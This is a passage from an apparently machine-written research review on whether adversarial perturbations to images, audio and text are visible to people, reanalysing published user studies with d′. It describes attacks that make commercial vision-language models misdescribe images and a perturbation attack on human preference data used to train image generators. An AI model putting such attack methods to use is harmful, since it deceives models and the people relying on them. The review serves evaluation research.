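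The clearest case is the attack that used Instagram's Nashville colour filter as its trigger. The filter altered about 99% of pixels and changed images more in L2 distance than any other attack in the study. People who had the original said the images differed 98.6% of the time, but people without it flagged the filtered images only 33% to 39% of the time. Combined with the pooled false-alarm rates, this gives a d′ of at most 0.87 for people who had samples and at most 0.44 for people who had nothing to compare against.

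These low figures don't show that people failed to notice the filter. Liu and colleagues asked whether an image was benign or suspicious, and someone who noticed the filter might still reasonably call the photograph benign. The detection rate might well have been higher if they had told participants that filters count as modifications, as Fazlija and colleagues did.

Distance from the original predicts how often people detect a change much better when they see the original beside it than when they don't. Liu and colleagues ranked attacks by each of 24 measures of image similarity or quality, then compared each ranking with how often people detected the attacks. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.80 for L2 when people saw the original, 0.57 when they saw samples and 0.45 when they saw neither. Eleven of the 24 measures had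 correlations above 0.7 in the side-by-side task, and none did in the other two.

Among attacks that only add noise, however, L2 distance correlated with detection at 0.75 when people were shown samples and 0.70 without them. Stronger noise moves an image further from its original and makes it look odder, whereas a filter can move an image just as far without making it look odd.

An imperceptible change is usually inconspicuous too, but not when the clean image already looks suspicious. People with no original to compare against flagged almost half of the clean MNIST-M images, and they would have flagged invisibly altered ones about as often. The fair baseline for modified images is therefore the rate at which people flag clean images of the same kind, not zero.

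Two studies of speech also put both kinds of question to people. The attacker in each alters a recording so that software transcribes it as a different sentence. Qin and colleagues hid their perturbations under louder sounds at nearby frequencies, which make quieter ones hard to hear. They recruited 80 people online and gave each person one of three tasks:

- Some heard one recording and said whether it contained any noise. They reported noise in 23% of the modified recordings and 19% of the clean ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.
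- Others heard a clean recording and its modified version and chose the one that sounded more natural. They chose the clean one 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing.
- The rest said whether two recordings were identical. They heard a difference in 24% of the pairs that contained a modified recording, and in 15% of the pairs that repeated the same one.

The d′ for single recordings is about 0.14. For choosing between two recordings, d′ = √2 × z(share correct), which gives about 0.58. The perturbations were thus close to inconspicuous, although people could still detect them when they had the original. This is probably because clean recordings vary in how noisy they are, so someone who hears only one recording can't tell whether a little of its noise was added. A listener who also has the original can ignore everything the two recordings share.

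In a more recent experiment, having the original made little difference. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) asked the same 25 colleagues and friends all three kinds of question. The best-hidden of their four attacks also relied on louder sounds to mask the perturbation. When listeners heard recordings alone, they judged 64% of these and 18% of the originals to be not clean, a d′ of about 1.27. When they had to pick the original from two recordings, they were right 80% of the time, a d′ of about 1.19. The perturbation probably sounded unusual to these listeners even without the original for comparison. Each percentage rests on only about 50 judgements, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from having the original.

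Their results for a cruder attack show that listeners could hear that two recordings differed without always knowing which one was altered. Nobody called the modified recording identical to the original, but in a fifth of cases listeners picked the modified one as the original. The phrase "side by side" doesn't distinguish between these two abilities.

### What different side-by-side tests can support

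In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could spot a difference between two images shown side by side. They compared an ordinary attack, which changes the whole image, with a version that confines the changes to busy regions, where people find them harder to see. The 35 participants judged 240 pairs of ImageNet photographs, seeing each pair for five seconds and then clicking "Identical" or "Different". A third of the pairs showed the same image twice, a third showed the original with the ordinary attack, and a third showed the original with the version confined to busy regions.

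Participants almost always clicked "Identical" for identical pairs, and they clicked it much more often for the hidden attack's pairs than for the ordinary attack's. Göpfert and colleagues conclude that people do not perceive the hidden attack's images as different from their originals. But one of their own tests contradicts this, since it rejected, with a very low p-value, the hypothesis that people call the hidden attack's pairs identical at least as often as truly identical ones. People did see a difference, though less often than with the ordinary attack.

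Göpfert and colleagues also point out that participants clicked "Identical" for the hidden attack more than half of the time. But when the images were the same, participants clicked "Identical" nearly every time. That rate is the right benchmark, not the 50% expected from random clicking, because people who see no difference don't click at random.

The identical pairs make this design useful because they supply a false-alarm rate. With them, an experimenter can show that people see a change and can rank attacks by how often they see it. No study of limited size can rule out a tiny difference, so an experimenter who wants to claim imperceptibility has to decide beforehand how small a difference in rates to ignore, as Fazlija and colleagues did with their tolerance.

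Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, used a rating scale instead. They made 360 adversarial images from 12 photographs, using six attacks at five strengths. Eighteen people viewed each image on a calibrated screen, with the original always on the left, and knew which was which. The participants rated the damage on a five-point scale from the television industry, on which 5 means imperceptible, 4 perceptible but not annoying, and 1 very annoying.

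This design suits large differences. The ratings covered the whole scale, so Fezza and colleagues could test how well different distance measures agree with human judgement. L∞ agreed least, with a correlation of 0.52 with the average rating, compared with 0.91 for L2 and 0.98 for a measure modelled on human vision.

It is much less suited to showing that a change is imperceptible. All 360 images were adversarial, so nobody knows how often people would have given an unmodified image a 4. Averaging also hides the people who noticed. If half the participants rate an image 5 and half rate it 4, the average is 4.5, which looks close to imperceptible even though half of them saw the change.

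Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, designed a same-or-different test to find out whether people could see perturbations that change the activity of neurons in monkeys' brains. Their 50 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, saw two images in quick succession, each for a tenth of a second. Each perturbed image and its clean version were used in four trials: perturbed then clean, clean then perturbed, perturbed twice, and clean twice. Someone who always answers "different" gets half of these right, which is no better than guessing. Someone who answers "different" whenever they notice noise gets the trial that repeats the perturbed image wrong.

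For perturbations with an L2 norm of 1, participants were right 51% of the time. They were right 97.4% of the time on check trials with two unrelated photographs, so they were paying attention. This is good evidence that people cannot see such a change in a tenth of a second, but weak evidence about longer viewing. Accuracy in a balanced design can also understate what cautious people see. Someone who answers "different" for 10% of the pairs that differ and 2% of the pairs that don't is right only 54% of the time, despite being five times as likely to say "different" when there is a difference.

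*SSTA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that shifts pixels slightly within the main object in a photograph and adds no noise. More than 20 participants compared images with a clean original. They had 100 seconds for each image and could zoom in. They judged 88.98% of the attack's images to be the same as the original.

The researchers claim that their images are inconspicuous as well as imperceptible. They tested only whether people could spot a change beside the original, but the inference is reasonable if the originals look normal. Participants picked out the images from three rival attacks in more than 90%, 55% and 30% of judgements, and the researchers conclude that people can very easily tell that somebody has tampered with them. A comparison with the original doesn't show that. In *Hide and Seek*, the Instagram filter was just as easy to spot beside the original,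 but most people who saw the filtered image alone accepted it as benign.

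## How often people notice standard perturbations in a single image

Published norm-bounded attacks usually change each colour value by at most 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255, and many papers describe the result as imperceptible. Several research teams have tested this claim by showing people such images one at a time, without the original. At 8/255, participants picked out over 80% of the modified images in one study and fewer than 1% in another. The teams asked different questions about different pictures, and some did not report how often participants also flagged clean images.

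### Two surveys with opposite results

Redgrave and Czajka ran the larger survey for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They recruited 330 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and showed each person 50 images of birds, 224 pixels square. The images were ten photographs in five versions each, one clean and four with noise at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, computed to fool a neural network. Participants judged whether each image was perturbed. Beforehand, they saw a clean image and one with noise at 8/255, then another clean image and one with noise at 1/255, as a warning that the task could be hard.

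Participants almost always missed the noise at 1/255. They flagged most images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that people may notice noise at 8/255 too easily for such an image to count as a successful attack. An attacker who knows the model's parameters doesn't need that much noise. On the bird photographs, noise at 1/255 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, a common image classifier, from 73.7% to 0.15%.

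The false-alarm rate appears only as a bar in a chart, without a number, so d′ is uncertain. Participants presumably flagged clean images no more often than images with noise at 1/255, which they almost never flagged. If they flagged fewer than 20% of the clean images, their d′ at 8/255 was above 1.68. If they flagged 10%, it was about 2.1.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, report much lower detection rates for their own attack, M-Attack-V2. It alters a photograph so that commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images, describe a different picture. Participants saw 50 images in random order, half of them perturbed, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". At 16/255, they correctly labelled 42% of the perturbed images and 98% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they correctly labelled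 27.4% of the perturbed images and 93.1% of the clean ones.

The researchers stress that 58% of the images at 16/255 got past people who were looking for perturbations. But these participants were also very reluctant to say "perturbed". They wrongly flagged only about one clean image in 50, and that caution hides how well they could see the noise:

- At 16/255: d′ = z(0.42) − z(0.02) = −0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85
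- At 8/255: d′ = z(0.274) − z(0.069) = −0.60 + 1.48 = 0.88

Someone with the same d′ but a neutral cut-off (c = 0) would flag 82% rather than 42% of the perturbed images at 16/255, along with 18% of the clean ones. At 8/255 the same person would flag 67% of the perturbed images and 33% of the clean ones.

The d′ of 1.85 is imprecise because small changes in a false-alarm rate near zero change d′ a lot. The score on clean images varied by 1.6 points between the ten groups of participants, and shifting it by that much in either direction gives a d′ between 1.6 and 2.45. Even 1.6 is well above the d′ for 8/255.

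### Why the figures disagree

Differences in how cautiously participants flagged images explain only part of the gap between the two surveys. To flag 80% of the images perturbed at 8/255, Zhao and colleagues' participants would also have had to flag almost half of the clean ones. The people who judged birds probably didn't flag that many clean images, so they must have seen the noise better.

The practice examples would have helped participants notice perturbations, because they showed what to look for. The survey also showed each bird in five versions, one of them clean, so participants could compare a noisy image with a cleaner copy they remembered. This puts the task somewhere between no-reference and side-by-side detection. Four-fifths of the images were perturbed, which may have encouraged participants to report a perturbation.

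The pictures themselves may have mattered. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* points out that noise stands out more in smooth areas than in detailed ones. Bird photographs often have plain sky or a blurred background, where even faint noise is easier to see.

Faces also have smooth areas. In that paper's user study, 72 people rated the artifacts in portraits from 1 to 5. They gave a 4 or 5 to 7.4% of the originals, and to 61.1% and 74.1% of the images from two older attacks with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). If a 4 or 5 counts as flagging the image, d′ is 1.73 for the first attack and 2.09 for the second. The paper's own attack, which combines noise of 0.02 (about 5/255) with a change in the lighting of the face, received a 4 or 5 34.5% of the time, for a d′ of 1.05.

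The wording of the question can also lower the measured detection rate. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack on the human preference data that developers use to train image generators. Annotators looked for anomalous images among computer-generated pictures, some of which had perturbations of up to 8/255. They flagged only 0.83% of the perturbed pictures. Three annotators checked each picture, and the study covered only 120 pairs of pictures per condition. People may well overlook slight graininess when asked about anomalies, particularly in computer-generated pictures. The low rate is good evidence that such images can pass a routine check, but it doesn't show that the annotators couldn't see the noise.

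Attacks with the same budget can also produce noise of different strength, because some use more of the budget than others. Zhao and colleagues measured the average change per colour value for several attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. It was about 8 steps for M-Attack and about 10 for its successor, M-Attack-V2. Two older attacks, AnyAttack and SSA-CWA, averaged about 14 and 15.

In a second test, ten people saw 40 images, ten from each of these four attacks. They were told that exactly half of the images were perturbed and asked to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of AnyAttack's images, 54% of SSA-CWA's, 32% of M-Attack-V2's and 30% of M-Attack's. AnyAttack was much easier to spot than SSA-CWA although its average change was slightly smaller, so the pattern of the noise matters as well as its strength.

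All 40 images were perturbed and everyone had to pick 20, so the four percentages had to average 50% and don't show how many images people would accept as clean. The 30% for M-Attack means that its images looked cleaner than the others, not that 70% of them looked untouched.

### An older study without clean images

Missing false-alarm rates are an old problem. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, had 130 workers on Mechanical Turk judge single images as "natural and realistic" or not, and collected 1,953 judgements. The photographs came from five ImageNet categories, including backpacks and mailboxes. The study compared three attacks:

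- Projected gradient descent at 16/255, confined to the main object in the photograph. Workers called 77.3% of these images natural.
- An adversarial patch, which covers a circular part of the object with a conspicuous pattern. Workers called 19.0% natural.
- The researchers' own camouflage, which repaints part of the object in the style of another photograph from the same category, with no limit on the size of the change. Workers called 80.7% natural.

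Duan and colleagues conclude that their camouflage is as stealthy as the faint noise. The comparison is fair because the same workers judged both kinds of image in random order, and the 3.4-point gap could be due to chance. The figures also show that a large change can look far more natural than a patch.

We can't tell from these figures how close any of the images came to looking like ordinary photographs, because the workers saw no clean ones. They rejected 22.7% of the noisy images. If they would also have rejected 5% of clean photographs, d′ for the noise is 0.90, about the same as for M-Attack-V2 at 8/255. If they would have rejected 20%, d′ is 0.09 and the noise was practically undetectable. Neither rate is implausible, because some people might find ordinary snapshots of mailboxes unnatural.

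The table shows the share of images that participants flagged in these studies. For Duan and colleagues, this is the share that workers did not call natural.

| Study | Budget | Modified images flagged | Clean images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka, birds | 8/255 | over 80% | no number given | probably above 1.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues, M-Attack-V2 | 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 |
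| Zhao and colleagues, M-Attack-V2 | 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 |
| *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, two older attacks | about 13/255 | 61.1% and 74.1% | 7.4% | 1.73 and 2.09 |
| Duan and colleagues, noise on the object only | 16/255 | 22.7% | none shown | unknown |

### Attacks with no norm limit

When an attack has no norm limit, the claim that its changes are imperceptible depends entirely on what people see. Fazlija and colleagues tested six such attacks in SCOOTER. Each participant rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 modified ones, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Before the ratings, the researchers excluded people who failed a colour-blindness test or who picked the modified image in fewer than five of six practice pairs. They also discarded the ratings of anyone who failed two of six attention checks, which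 left 346 complete sets.

An ordinary significance test may fail to find a difference only because the study was too small. Fazlija and colleagues therefore started from the assumption that the average ratings of real and modified images differ by more than 0.2 points, and counted an attack as successful only if the data ruled that out. This takes two tests, one against people rating modified images more than 0.2 points higher than real ones, and one against people rating them more than 0.2 points lower. A gap of 0.2 would result if people rated one in five modified images a single step lower than a real one.

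The margin comes from the first three experiments. For each, the researchers drew 50 million random subsets of 50 participants and computed the average rating of real photographs in each subset. The most extreme average was about 0.19 away from that of the whole group, so they set the margin at 0.2. The margin therefore reflects how much average ratings vary from sample to sample, not how large a difference would make a viewer suspicious. Because each experiment had only 61 to 74 participants, the subsets overlapped heavily, and separate groups of 50 would probably differ by more.

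The choice hardly mattered in the end, because all six attacks failed by a wide margin:

| Attack | How it changes the photograph | Real images | Modified images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | shifts hue and saturation | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | recolours some regions | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | recolours regions with colours typical of real scenes | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
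| DiffAttack | alters the image inside an image generator | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | generates a new version close to the original | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | generates a new version that only loosely resembles the original | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

None of the six would have passed even with a margin of 1 point. Across all the experiments, the average gap divided by the spread of individual ratings is about 1.7. That can be read roughly as a d′, although a five-point scale fits the bell-curve model poorly.

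AdvPP came closest to passing, but it fooled the target classifier on only 8.1% of images. Natural Color Fool, which looked worst to people, succeeded on 92.2%. Participants who saw AdvPP's images were also less sure of the real photographs, rating them 0.59 on average, compared with 0.9 to 1.0 in most other experiments. Qin and colleagues' listeners showed the same effect with clean speech.

Two features of the experiment may have made the attacks easier to notice. The target was a ResNet-50 trained to withstand noise of up to 4/255, so the attacks may have had to change the photographs more than they would to fool an ordinary classifier. Some attacks also produced small images, 256 pixels square in AdvPP's case, while the real photographs kept their original dimensions, so a difference in sharpness might have helped people spot some of the altered images.

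However, a much smaller study points in the same direction. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), which also changes images with an image generator, eight people looked at single images and answered the question "Is this image original or modified?" They judged 91.5% of clean images and 19.0% of attacked images to be original, which gives a d′ of about 2.25.

### Whether 8/255 or 16/255 counts as imperceptible

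At 16/255, the evidence is against imperceptibility. Although M-Attack-V2 is one of the less conspicuous attacks at that budget, people who saw its images alone had a d′ of 1.85. The noise is even easier to find next to the original image. In the user study for *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw photographs of people next to perturbed copies and had to say which was perturbed, or that both were the same. They were correct 88.3% of the time at 16/255. As Duan and colleagues' results suggest, some attacks at this budget may still be inconspicuous, but only to observers who aren't looking for noise.

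At 8/255, the answer depends more on the observer. The same volunteers found the perturbed photograph in 60.8% of pairs, and people who judge single images do better than chance with every attack for which researchers have reported both rates. The best-supported claim is only that someone with no reason to suspect tampering may well not object to the image, which makes it inconspicuous to that person. Even for this claim, the annotators who flagged 0.83% of images are weak evidence because they saw so few images.

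Smaller perturbations have a stronger claim to being imperceptible, though the studies disagree on how small they must be. People mostly missed noise of 1/255 on the bird images but caught most of it at 4/255. The volunteers who compared photographs side by side were right only 35% of the time at 4/255, and the researchers call those images indistinguishable. The score doesn't show that, because volunteers who saw no difference should have answered "the same" and been wrong every time. They could have scored 35% by guessing among the three answers, or by seeing the noise in about a third of the pairs.

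Attackers who cannot see inside the model succeed less often with smaller budgets, so the budgets that work best against commercial models are the ones that people notice most. M-Attack-V2 succeeded against Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 94% of images at 16/255, 69% at 8/255 and 20% at 4/255.

Some researchers no longer infer from a perturbation's budget that people can't see it. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing software that detects AI-generated images, uses perturbations of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. Its creators measured how far each perturbed image was from its original with two standard measures of image similarity, but declined to call any of the perturbations imperceptible on that basis. SCOOTER's results support this caution. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight automated measures of image quality into one ranking, Natural Color Fool came first, although people found its images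 the least convincing.

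## Visible changes that leave the class unchanged

When an attacker doesn't need to hide a change, the change only has to preserve the input's true class. The attacker can then alter an image far more than the usual perturbation budgets allow, or replace whole words in a sentence. Anyone who claims that such an attack succeeded has to show that people would still give the altered input its original label. Some researchers have checked this carefully, while others have assumed it.

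### Digits on an altered background

Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of MNIST digits to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel (an L∞ limit), where 0 is black and 1 is white. By July 2018, other researchers had tried many times to break it within that limit and failed. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and required only that the image still clearly show its original digit.

To protect the digit, the attack divided each image into foreground and background. The foreground was every pixel brighter than 0.7, plus every pixel within two steps of such a pixel, counting steps up, down and sideways. The attack could change only background pixels, but by any amount. The classifier's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

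A simpler attack drew a randomly oriented line across the image and tried another if the classifier still gave the right answer. It required no knowledge of the model or its training data and found an error after a median of six queries. If every line had the same chance of working, about one in eight or nine would have fooled the classifier.

Training the classifier on a larger norm ball would not solve the problem. The L0, L2 and L∞ norms depend only on the sizes of the changes, not on which pixels change or whether they get brighter or darker. A ball large enough to include images with bright clutter in the background therefore also includes images in which equally large changes erase or redraw the digit.

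A white line that crosses 28 black pixels has an L0 norm of 28, an L∞ norm of 1 and an L2 norm of √28, or about 5.3. In Tramèr and colleagues' example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, with an L2 norm of at most √20, or about 4.5. Under any of the three norms, a ball that includes the line also includes the change from 3 to 5. A cluttered background that changes 500 pixels by 0.5 each has an L2 norm of 11.2, about four times the distance between the closest 4 and 9 in the data set.

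Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one under any of these norms.

A defender could instead allow large changes in the background and small ones on the strokes, but would need to know which pixels make up the digit. The rule about bright pixels works only because MNIST digits are white on black. For photographs, Gilmer and colleagues imagine an attacker marking the background by hand. Tramèr and colleagues proved that an ideal distance measure is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, so marking the background automatically for every image would be very hard.

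The digit attacks have their own weakness, since Gilmer and colleagues report no test in which people labelled the altered digits. The background attack is fairly unlikely to change a digit's class, because the untouched margin keeps the strokes separate from the clutter. The line attack is more likely to do so, because a line across the top of a 1 can turn it into a 7, and a classifier that then answers "7" is correct.

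### Photographs behind a mask

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested a much stronger visible change and had people label the images. They laid a semi-transparent grid of polygons over photographs. The mask people saw had seven hexagons in each row and column, each with a second hexagon inside it. The researchers did not compute the mask from any model's parameters, and they set no limit on the size of the change.

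Six people sorted photographs into ten visually distinct ImageNet classes, with no time limit. They judged 25 without a mask and 25 at each of three mask opacities. Five models classified the complete data set, choosing from the same ten classes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | No mask | 25% opacity | 38% opacity | 50% opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six people, average | 100.0 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
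| ResNet-50 | 99.9 | 89.3 | 52.1 | 26.2 |
| ResNet-50, also trained on masked images | 99.9 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 87.2 |
| ViT-B-16 | 99.7 | 98.2 | 90.0 | 59.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.3 | 96.3 | 87.4 | 69.1 |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0 | 99.3 | 95.8 | 86.5 |

The clearest result is for the ordinary ResNet-50, which got about 74% of the photographs wrong at 50% opacity, while people got about 7% wrong. Even if the mask had made every photograph that people missed unreadable, most of the network's answers would still be mistakes on readable photographs.

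In Zimmerli and colleagues' own figures, people had a clear lead over all the models only at 50% opacity, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that people were more robust than the models at every opacity. Three of the models beat the people at 25%, and the ResNet-50 trained on masked images also beat them at 38%. That network was trained on a different mask, a grid of triangles at 25% opacity, so its training carried over to hexagons.

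The researchers also write that even the best models failed on about 13% of the images that people identified correctly, but 13% is the models' error rate on all the images. People got 6.7% wrong, and if the best model failed on the same photographs, about half of its errors would be on pictures that people couldn't reliably identify either. The human figure is also rough, since it comes from six people judging 25 photographs each, with ten wrong answers out of 150.

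The test covers only ten classes that look very different from one another. Zimmerli and colleagues also applied the same mask at 50% opacity to ImageNet with all 1,000 classes. The mask made the ordinary ResNet-50 mislabel 99.6% of the images it had labelled correctly without the mask, compared with 18.3% for DINOv2-G, the most robust model. The human scores from the ten-class test don't show that the labels survived on the full set, because someone who can tell a dog from a truck through the hexagons may not be able to tell two breeds of retriever apart.

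### Attacks without a single original

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest in which attacks need not start from an original image. Models must distinguish birds from bicycles. Attackers know everything about the model and may submit any image, whether they altered an existing photograph or found one that the model gets wrong. An attack succeeds if, for example, every human judge agrees that the image unambiguously shows a bird and the model confidently answers "bicycle".

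Because a submission has no original, there is no label to preserve, and the judges have to decide its class themselves. Researchers who use a norm ball avoid this work because every image in the ball takes the original's label. The contest limited each team to ten images a day because people had to examine them all, and defenders could appeal if they disagreed with the judges.

Brown and colleagues chose the task so that the judges' answers would rarely be in doubt. They collected photographs from a public data set, asked several people to label each one as a bird, a bicycle or "ambiguous / not obvious", and kept only those on which everyone agreed. Using two everyday classes avoids cases like the two woodpeckers.

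A model could also abstain on any image, but the rules required at least 80% accuracy on a private set of clean photographs to stop models from abstaining on everything. Abstaining differs from the oracle's answer ⊥ because a model could abstain on a clear image of a bird without penalty. The contest therefore measured whether a model makes confident mistakes, not whether it always answers correctly.

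The paper proposes a contest whose condition on adversarial examples uses neither distance nor visibility. An image may look bizarre, as long as nobody doubts what it shows. Defences had to withstand a warm-up with three fixed attacks before the contest could open. Half of the prize money was for the first defence to survive 90 days of attacks, and the other half was for attackers. The paper reports no winner.

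A more recent attack lies between the contest and the usual approach of altering one picture. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, keep the thing in the picture, such as a particular corgi, and generate a new picture of it in a different pose or place. They describe the search with probability distributions:

p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x) · p_dis(x)

Here p_vic(x) is high for images that the attacked classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class. In an ordinary attack, p_dis(x) is high for images near the original. With squared L2 distance as the measure, p_dis is a Gaussian centred on the original. An image drawn from the product p_adv tends to be both near the original and assigned to the chosen class, which makes it a successful adversarial example.

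Zhang and colleagues replace the bell curve with a distribution over many pictures of the same object. For each of 26 objects, they took five or six photographs and used an image generator to make 30 more pictures with varied backgrounds and viewpoints. They then trained a second generator on the collection to produce new pictures of that object. This spreads p_dis over far more images, some of which already confuse the classifier, so the two distributions overlap more.

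For each object, the researchers tried to make a ResNet-50 predict each of 30 chosen classes, producing 780 pictures in total. The network predicted the chosen class for 97.8% of them, compared with 59.2% when the same method started from a single picture. The pictures transferred poorly to other networks. Even when the researchers selected pictures for attack strength, none of the eight other networks ranked the chosen class among its five most likely classes more than 11.5% of the time.

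Five annotators saw each generated picture beside an image of the object and answered whether the two showed the "same item". Pictures that only just fooled the network scored 96.5%, but the score fell to 88.1% when the researchers chose the pictures that fooled it most convincingly. The stronger attack was therefore worse at preserving the object.

The "same item" question doesn't quite suit a classifier that returns a single label. The instructions told annotators to answer yes even if the second picture had extra accessories. A picture of the corgi beside a pizza would pass, yet a classifier that answered "pizza" would not be wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks that transfer well often add clear features of the chosen class to the picture, and say they avoid this. But they didn't ask annotators to look for such features, so we can't tell from the 96.5% how many of the network's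 answers were defensible.

### How to test that a label survived

These experiments differ in what people saw, how they could answer and which images were checked. Each choice affects whether the results support the claim that a perturbation preserves the label.

Labellers should see images one at a time, and only one version of each, because people tend to give similar images the same label when they can compare them. A comparison like the corgi test instead checks whether two pictures show the same object.

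Labellers also need a way to say that they can't tell. Suppose an attack makes 20% of the images in a two-class task unreadable. Labellers who must choose anyway will guess right on half of those and score 90%, so the attack will seem to have made only 10% of the images unreadable. With ten classes, as in the mask test, guessing inflates the score much less. The contest avoids this problem by allowing the answer "ambiguous / not obvious".

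When labellers disagree about an altered image, a rule is needed to decide whether it kept its label, and the right rule depends on the purpose. Suppose that each labeller recognises an altered image correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. All five labellers will be right on only 59% of the images, but a majority will be right on 99%. Requiring unanimity suits the contest, where the attacker has to prove that an image is unambiguous. It would underestimate how many images keep their label, because one careless answer would count as a lost label. Tramèr and colleagues' threshold of 70% lies between a simple majority and unanimity.

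Labelling tests need clean images as a baseline, just as detection tests do. In the mask test, everyone labelled every unmasked photograph correctly, so the mask probably caused all ten errors at the highest opacity. If people had scored only 94% on the clean photographs, 93.3% on the masked ones would have meant that the mask barely reduced accuracy.

An average can hide which images lost their label. The ten errors might fall on ten different photographs, each of which the other five people recognised, or on two photographs that almost nobody could recognise. A majority rule would count no lost labels in the first case and two in the second. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by reporting agreement for each image.

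The altered images that people need to label are the successful attacks, meaning those counted as classifier errors, because images whose class really changed are more common among them than among altered images in general. Suppose that random lines change the class of 5% of digits, that the classifier outputs the new class each time, and that it also errs on 6% of the digits that kept their class. In a random sample of altered digits, about 95% will have kept their class. But almost half of the classifier's supposed errors, 5 out of every 10.7, will be correct answers.

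### Changing the words of a text

A reader who has both versions of a text can see every change, apart from tricks such as replacing a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, so the usual definition of an adversarial image has no clear counterpart for text. An attack on a text classifier therefore mainly has to preserve the label, and sometimes the altered text must also raise no suspicion.

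"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" sorts the requirements that attacks claim to meet into four kinds, and illustrates them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" An altered text may have to keep the original meaning, stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, or look unmodified. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning. A version with "gonna" keeps the meaning, but a reader who knows Shakespeare would suspect that it had been altered.

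Morris and colleagues then tested two leading attacks, GeneticAttack and TextFooler, on classifiers that label film and business reviews as positive or negative. Both attacks replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. People saw the original and altered text and rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the researchers' required average of 4.

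The question was deliberately worded this way because earlier studies had often asked how similar the two texts were. People may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning.

Counting altered texts whose true class has changed can distort an attack's success rate. For example, TextFooler changed a review that called a film riveting and surprisingly romantic to one that called it baffling and surprisingly sappy. This counted as a success because the classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, but most readers would probably also call the altered review negative.

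A grammar checker also found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples and about a third of GeneticAttack's. The altered sentences were noticeable too. People who saw single sentences from film reviews, some real and some altered by TextFooler, correctly identified which kind they were seeing 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is a d′ of about 1.0 if they were equally good at recognising both kinds.

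Morris and colleagues modified TextFooler to see how well an attack could do with stricter rules. Both versions compare words using embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the words are related. The original accepted a replacement word if its similarity to the old one was at least 0.5, where 1 is the maximum. The modified version, TFAdjusted, required 0.9, as well as a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences, and rejected new grammatical errors. The researchers chose the two similarity thresholds by asking people which changes preserved the meaning. The table includes two further data sets, SNLI and MNLI, in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers did not collect human ratings for these.

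| Data set | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

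With the stricter rules, people could identify the altered film-review sentences only 58.8% of the time, a d′ of about 0.44 on the same assumption. The attack success rate fell by more than 70 points on every data set. Most of the fall came from the rule for single words. Removing only that rule raised the success rate to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar check changed it by about one point.

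A strict filter also rejects good paraphrases that score below the threshold, so some of the successes TextFooler lost in the 70-point fall may have been valid. The true rate of valid attacks probably lies between the two columns. The comparison shows that an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how strictly the attack preserves the label. TextFooler had originally appeared to beat GeneticAttack, but only because it accepted worse synonyms. When Morris and colleagues gave both the same rules, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% under the loose rules and 12.0% to 10.6% under the strict ones, though it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

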